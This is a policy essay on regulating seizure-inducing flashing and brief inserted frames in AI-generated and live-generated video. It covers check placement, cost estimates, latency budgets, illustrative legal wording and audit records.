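The numerical limits can apply to generated video almost unchanged, because they concern what reaches the viewer's eyes. Nobody knows which screen will show a clip, so the area limit should come from the web guidelines. The rule for counting flashes has to be more exact, because software will apply the limits millions of times, and companies that count differently will often reach different results.

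Generated video is easier to test before release than television, because a finished clip doesn't have to air at a scheduled time. The exception is video generated while people watch.

Broadcast rules hold a single licensee responsible, but generated video has no equivalent, because the provider, the user and the platform each control only part of the process. Even in television, the ITU says that "no single organization has end-to-end control over this effect", since the screen and the room matter too, yet Ofcom still holds the channel responsible. A regulator could similarly hold the provider responsible for the file it delivers and the platform for the file it plays. They would test some clips twice, but the second test is useful because the user or the platform may have changed the file after the first.

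Someone has to claim the editorial exception and give a reason. At Netflix, a production whose sequence fails the test can keep it by confirming that a change would harm the creative intent and telling its Netflix contacts. Netflix may then add a warning. This is much more lenient than Ofcom's exception, but it still identifies who made the decision. A generator can't make that decision, so the exception should apply only when a user asked for the flashing and wants to keep it.

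Complaints work much less well for generated video than for television. A television programme with a million viewers reaches about 250 photosensitive people, and several may complain about the same sequence. A thousand generated clips with a thousand views each reach the same number, but every complaint would concern a different clip. Someone who has a seizure while scrolling may not know which clip caused it. A regulator therefore has to audit clips regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

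Penalties should depend mainly on how often a service's clips fail in those audits. The trade body CCIA argues that several isolated complaints about different licensed titles don't prove a systemic failure. That is fair for a streaming catalogue, whose titles come from many producers, but less convincing for a generator, because one model made all the clips and a single fault could explain many of the failures.

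The ban on subliminal images carries over only for deliberate messages. Accidental frames need a duty to find and remove them instead.

### Where to put the check

A check can run in the generator before delivery, on the platform at upload, or on the viewer's device.

| | Generator | Platform | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The finished file, the prompt and the model version | The uploaded file, from any source, and the version it will show | The real brightness, size and order of what the viewer watches |
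| What it misses | Later edits, and clips from models that people run privately | Clips that people watch or share elsewhere | Flashing before the filter reacts, and everything if the filter is off |
| Who pays | The provider, and so its customers | The platform | The device maker, and the viewer in picture quality |
| How to audit it | Send it prompts and test the clips | Upload clips with known results | Play known clips on each model of device |

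#### In the generator

The provider can repair a clip most easily, because it can regenerate the clip before anyone sees it. It has to test the output as well as the prompt, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful video. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a generator was given harmless requests set in risky situations. An automatic judge found harmful content in 23.8% of the resulting videos, compared with 2.7% for ordinary requests. The test looked for harms such as pornography and disturbing imagery, not flashing, but a prompt filter would have the same difficulty with a request for a nightclub scene that results in a strobing video.

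Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its provider can't test the clips people make with it. The provider could include a flash test in the download, but users could remove it.

#### On the platform

A platform can catch clips from private models and clips edited after the provider's test. It can also test the compressed version that viewers will receive. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the company checked prompts and multiple frames of the output when Sora created a video, then scanned everything in the app's feed. The descriptions of these checks don't mention flashing, but a flash test could have run at both points.

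Testing each upload separately misses flashing that spans two clips. Two flashes at the end of one clip and two at the start of the next can fall within a second, although both clips pass alone. The same can happen when a clip loops. The platform could store the number of changes in the first and last second of every clip. If the last second of one clip and the first second of the next contain more than six changes in total, it could put a second of steady picture between them.

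#### On the device

The actual brightness and size of a picture can be determined only on the device that displays it. For example, the Trace Center's beacon animation is 128 pixels square, which is too small to fail the web limit, but it can fail if a web page enlarges it.

An auditor could test a filter such as Apple's in a laboratory but would need the manufacturer's data to find out how many people have turned it on.

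The best arrangement is to require both the provider and the platform to test video, and to treat the device as extra protection for people who know they need it. If a regulator could require testing in only one place, the platform would be the better choice for public video, because its test would cover video from every source. That test would not protect people who watch clips only in the generator's app.

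### What a million tests would cost

HardingFPA sells a server edition of its flash test that can analyse two HD streams at once, faster than real time. The estimate below assumes exactly real-time speed and uses the hourly price of a rented computer with eight virtual processors. That price, from Holori's *AWS c7i.2xlarge Price*, is for one American region in July 2026. The server edition runs on Windows, which adds a licence fee according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*.

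| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of video | 1,000,000 × 10 seconds | 2,778 hours |
| Computer time | 2,778 hours / 2 streams | 1,389 hours |
| Computer rental | Assumed to exclude Windows | $0.357 an hour |
| Windows licence | 8 processors × $0.046 | $0.368 an hour |
| Total | 1,389 × $0.725 | About $1,007 |

The test costs about a tenth of a cent per clip. Generating ten seconds of video costs roughly 13 cents at Vidu's cheapest rate, so testing would add less than 1%. Testing a million clips a day would take 58 such computers running continuously. A real-time test would also delay each ten-second clip by ten seconds, unless the provider split the clip among several computers or used faster software.

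The weakest assumption in this estimate is the computer's speed, because the hardware behind HardingFPA's quoted speed isn't given. If the rented computer were ten times slower, the total would be about $10,000, or one cent per clip. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the HardingFPA licence, storage, data transfer and any file conversion.

Free software on Linux could be cheaper. DoiT's *AWS EC2 c7i.xlarge* lists a computer with four processors at $0.1785 an hour, or as little as $0.0531 for spare capacity that AWS can take back. If it could test clips one at a time in real time, a million clips would cost about $500 at the full price or $150 at the lowest.

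Reviewing failed clips could cost more than finding them. If the test wrongly failed 1% of clips, or about 10,000, and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take 83 hours and cost about $1,700 at an assumed $20 an hour. The provider could avoid most of these reviews by regenerating failed clips automatically, which would cost about $1,300 at Vidu's price.

A search for brief harmful frames can reuse the decoded video. If 1 in 20 of a million clips contained an outlier frame and the provider sent four frames from each of those clips to a classifier, it would classify 200,000 images. That would add $200 at AWS's list price of $0.001 an image. The provider would also need computing for the frame comparison and time to review alerts.

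### Video generated as people watch

Some models now generate video continuously while the user steers it. Google opened one of these to paying American subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). A user describes a world and then explores it for 60 seconds. A flash test could check the downloaded session before the user shares it, but the user has already watched it by then. According to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, the same prompts can produce different results, so a new session could fail the test even if an earlier one from the same prompts passed.

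Decart's *Mirage* restyles live camera footage. PetaPixel's *Mirage is the World’s First AI Video That Can Transform Live Footage* (2025) gives its speed as 20 frames a second, with a delay of about 100 ms. The service would have to check the restyled video for flashes, because it could flash even when the camera footage is steady.

#### Stopping the fourth flash

The limits allow three flashes in any second, so a live check that tracks flashes over the past second can let three through and act before the fourth. A check for an image such as a mutilated body has to act before the first frame is shown, because a viewer can see the image in a single frame.

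In the nightclub clip, half the screen changes brightness every 125 ms. If the first change comes at 0 ms, the sixth comes at 625 ms and completes the third flash. The seventh, at 750 ms, would start a fourth flash. The service can dim each new frame to keep that half of the screen dark until more than a second has passed since the first change. At 24 frames a second, the next bright frame could appear at 1,042 ms. The check uses only the current frame and the past second of video, so the only delay it adds is its computing time.

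On its own, this method would allow three flashes a second indefinitely, or up to 180 in a 60-second session. The ITU cautions about long sequences, so a live service should also reduce the contrast if flashing stays close to the limits for more than five seconds.

Pendyala tested a simpler way to soften flashing in real time. The program darkens the flashing area and blends in the average colour of the past 15 frames. To save time, it samples a grid of 50 by 50 points instead of every pixel. On 200 videos that PEAT had rated risky, the program removed 92% of the flashing frames. The share of videos that would then pass could be much lower, because a video can fail on a few remaining flashes.

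Electronic Arts' game plugin is a precedent for checking pictures when there is no finished video. A generated world needs the same check during every user's session, because developers can't view the model's output in advance.

#### How long the check can take

If the user is steering the video, a check can't delay each picture for long. In *FastFrames*, Chou, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people noticed delays of about 50 to 60 ms, and they aimed for less than 50 ms. Their smaller model responds in 36 ms, which leaves 14 ms for a check. Their larger model takes 45 ms, which leaves only 5 ms. Each picture has about 400,000 pixels, so comparing it with the previous one takes far less computation than generating it, but a slow, general-purpose flash test might take too long.

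*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a short queue of generated frames that would be a suitable place for the check. The frames in the queue are already complete pictures. The game model makes two frames in about 70 ms and the queue sends one every 50 ms, which leaves about 15 ms to spare per frame.

Delay matters much less when viewers only watch. A service can hold a live stream for a second or more and examine it before anyone sees it. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (2025) includes photosensitivity triggers among the risks of live video. It points out that a platform can't block a whole live stream in advance and must instead analyse the stream as it runs and block it when the harmful part begins.

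#### Harmful images in a live stream

Finding a stray frame live is harder than counting flashes, because the frame looks like an ordinary cut until the next frames arrive. To recognise a four-frame insert at 24 frames a second, the service would have to hold back five frames, or about 208 ms, which is too long for a fast game.

Some generators avoid this problem because they make several frames at a time. The main one Cao and colleagues tested produces 81 frames in seven chunks, at 16 frames a second. Each chunk after the first has 12 frames, or three-quarters of a second of video. The service can compare all 12 before releasing any, though an insert at the end of a chunk would still look like a cut.

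Cao and colleagues measured how many harmful frames a viewer would see before a check stopped the stream. With no check, the average was 46.25 of the 81 frames. Checking every chunk with an accurate but computationally intensive video model reduced it to 0.91. They then trained a small program to select suspicious chunks for that model, using the generator's internal data. This left 2.35 harmful frames, but the video model checked only about a fifteenth as many frames in harmless streams. Selecting chunks at random, with the same amount of computation, left 37.20.

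This division of work would suit a live service that also has to check for flashing. Counting flashes takes little enough computation to do on every frame, and only the suspicious chunks need the more computationally demanding model.

Hiding a bad chunk may not be enough, because a live generator uses its earlier output to make the next chunk. Cao and colleagues note that a harmful chunk in the generator's memory makes later chunks more likely to show the same content, even if the prompt changes. Flashing could persist in the same way. If dimming has to continue for more than a few seconds, the service should probably restart the scene from a point before the flashing began.

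### Objections to a rule

#### Dangerous flashing is too rare

The ITU says that harmful flashing is rare in natural-looking scenes, and gives photographers' flashes and disco strobes as examples of where it occurs. Nobody has published the rate for generated video, so it could be even lower. If one clip in a million were dangerous, a provider would spend about $1,000 on computing to find it.

The value of testing a clip depends on its audience. At 1 photosensitive person in 4,000, a clip with 40 views has about a 1% chance of reaching one. Testing is therefore most worthwhile for clips that a platform plays automatically to large audiences. Testing private clips does less good, but it costs only a tenth of a cent per clip, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out.

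The shortage of good testing software is a better reason for caution. In the Trace Center's *D2*, which describes the planned replacement for PEAT, the researcher J. Bern Jordan says there is "a real shortage of tools that do this accurately". A reliable free test should be available before a regulator requires small companies to use one.

#### Limits harm art

Some artists want flashing, and slowing it down can ruin the work. Their supporters can reasonably argue that adults should be free to watch it, as they are free to take other risks. But many people at risk don't know they are, so they can't make an informed choice.

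Opt-in viewing is still a tolerable compromise for a small number of works that flash deliberately. A static warning screen, no automatic play and no recommendations would greatly reduce the number of people who see the work, and so the number at risk. The artist could also offer a slower version as the default. These measures don't help a user whose birthday video flashes by accident and who has no artistic reason to keep the flashing.

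#### A rule should cover all video

Flashing images are equally dangerous whether they were filmed or generated. A rule for generated video alone would also require platforms to determine whether each clip was generated, which is often harder than measuring the flashing. The rule for platforms should therefore cover every upload.

The cost is then much larger. At the estimate above, a platform that received 100 million ten-second clips a day would spend about $100,000 a day on computing, or $37 million a year. It could reduce this cost by showing each new clip as a still picture until someone presses play, and testing only the clips it wants to play automatically. That would save money on clips almost nobody watches, but anyone who pressed play on an untested clip would still be at risk.

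Providers of generators can still have a separate duty for the clips their generators make, because they have the file first and can easily replace it. This duty doesn't depend on generated flashing being more dangerous.

#### Nobody can measure a subliminal ban

A ban that depends on what viewers notice would require an experiment for every disputed clip. A disclosure rule is easier to apply because it depends on whether someone deliberately inserted a message and whether they told viewers, and a prompt or an editing history can often show both.

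People who want to deceive viewers won't disclose anything. But if a frame comparison finds a hidden logo and the user asked for it in the prompt, the regulator can make its case without proving that anyone saw the logo or bought the product. Clips from private models remain a problem because the user can delete the prompt, but the platform can still remove the frame even if nobody can prove who meant to put it there.

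### Illustrative wording

The two drafts below are illustrations and not the text of any law.

**Illustration A: flashing**

1. A provider must test every finished video before delivering it. A platform must test every video, whoever or whatever made it, before playing it automatically.
2. A video fails if the same flashing has more than six changes in any one-second period, counting changes at both ends of the period, and covers more than a quarter of any block of 416 by 416 CSS pixels. The service must apply this test at the largest size at which it shows the video.
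3. A change counts if it reaches the luminance threshold in ITU recommendation BT.1702-3, or if it meets W3C's definition of a change to or from saturated red.
4. The test software must give the correct result for every clip in a reference set that the regulator publishes.
5. The service must repair or withhold a video that fails, unless an adult user deliberately requested the flashing and asks to keep it. A platform may show such a video only to adults who press play after a warning on a still screen. It must not recommend the video or play it on a loop.
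6. A service that generates video as people watch must check each frame before showing it. It must alter or withhold any frame that would make the video fail.

Paragraph 2 is deliberately strict. The earlier clip that changes every four frames would fail it, whereas the ITU's wording leaves unclear whether that clip would pass. The reference clips in paragraph 4 would settle other cases that are hard to describe in words, such as a fast-moving van or a lamp that brightens slowly. A complete rule would also need limits on stripes, which could come from the ITU's attachment.

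**Illustration B: brief frames**

1. A service that checks video for harmful content must also check every picture that lasts no more than 200 ms or four frames, whichever is longer, and differs sharply from the pictures before and after it.
2. If that picture breaks the service's content rules, the service must remove it before showing the video.
3. Anyone who deliberately inserts a picture, word or logo of that length to promote something or persuade viewers must tell them before the video starts.
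4. Failing to tell viewers is a breach whether or not anyone noticed the insertion or acted on it.

The minimum of four frames lets the check detect a fault that affects a whole position in the compressed video. The Australian regulator's two-frame limit would miss it. "Differs sharply" needs a numerical threshold, which the regulator could set using another set of reference clips. In a very fast montage, every shot might be short enough to need checking under paragraph 1, but only deliberate messages would need disclosure.

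### The records an auditor would need

An auditor has to be able to connect a result to the exact file that people watched. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on live video editing, recommends keeping the safety decision, the model version and the policy version, while storing as little personal data as possible. For flashing and brief frames, the records should also include:

- **The file.** A digital fingerprint of the tested file and of the delivered one, with the length, frame rate, resolution and brightness format. Netflix's guidance has described testing HDR productions through a converted SDR version, so the record should identify any conversion.
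- **The test.** The name and version of the software, its settings and the standard it applied. PyPI's *IRIS-PSE-Detection* warns that this Python version of IRIS can give slightly different results from the original near the thresholds. Its stripe test is also optional, so the record should show whether it was on.
- **The result.** A pass or fail for each hazard, with the time and area of any failure. HardingFPA's server can export failing sequences as data files as well as PDFs, which helps if there are thousands.
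- **The action.** Whether the service repaired, replaced or withheld the clip, and the result of the new test. If it allowed an exception, the record should identify who asked for it and why.
- **Brief frames.** The flagged picture and its neighbours, the reviewer's decision, and any disclosure. The prompt or editing history matters if someone may have inserted the picture deliberately.
- **Live sessions.** When the service dimmed or withheld frames, how long the check took, and a sample of what viewers actually saw.

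The auditor shouldn't rely on these records alone, because a service could keep perfect records of a test with the wrong settings. The auditor should also submit clips with known results and use different software to retest a random sample of the clips that passed.
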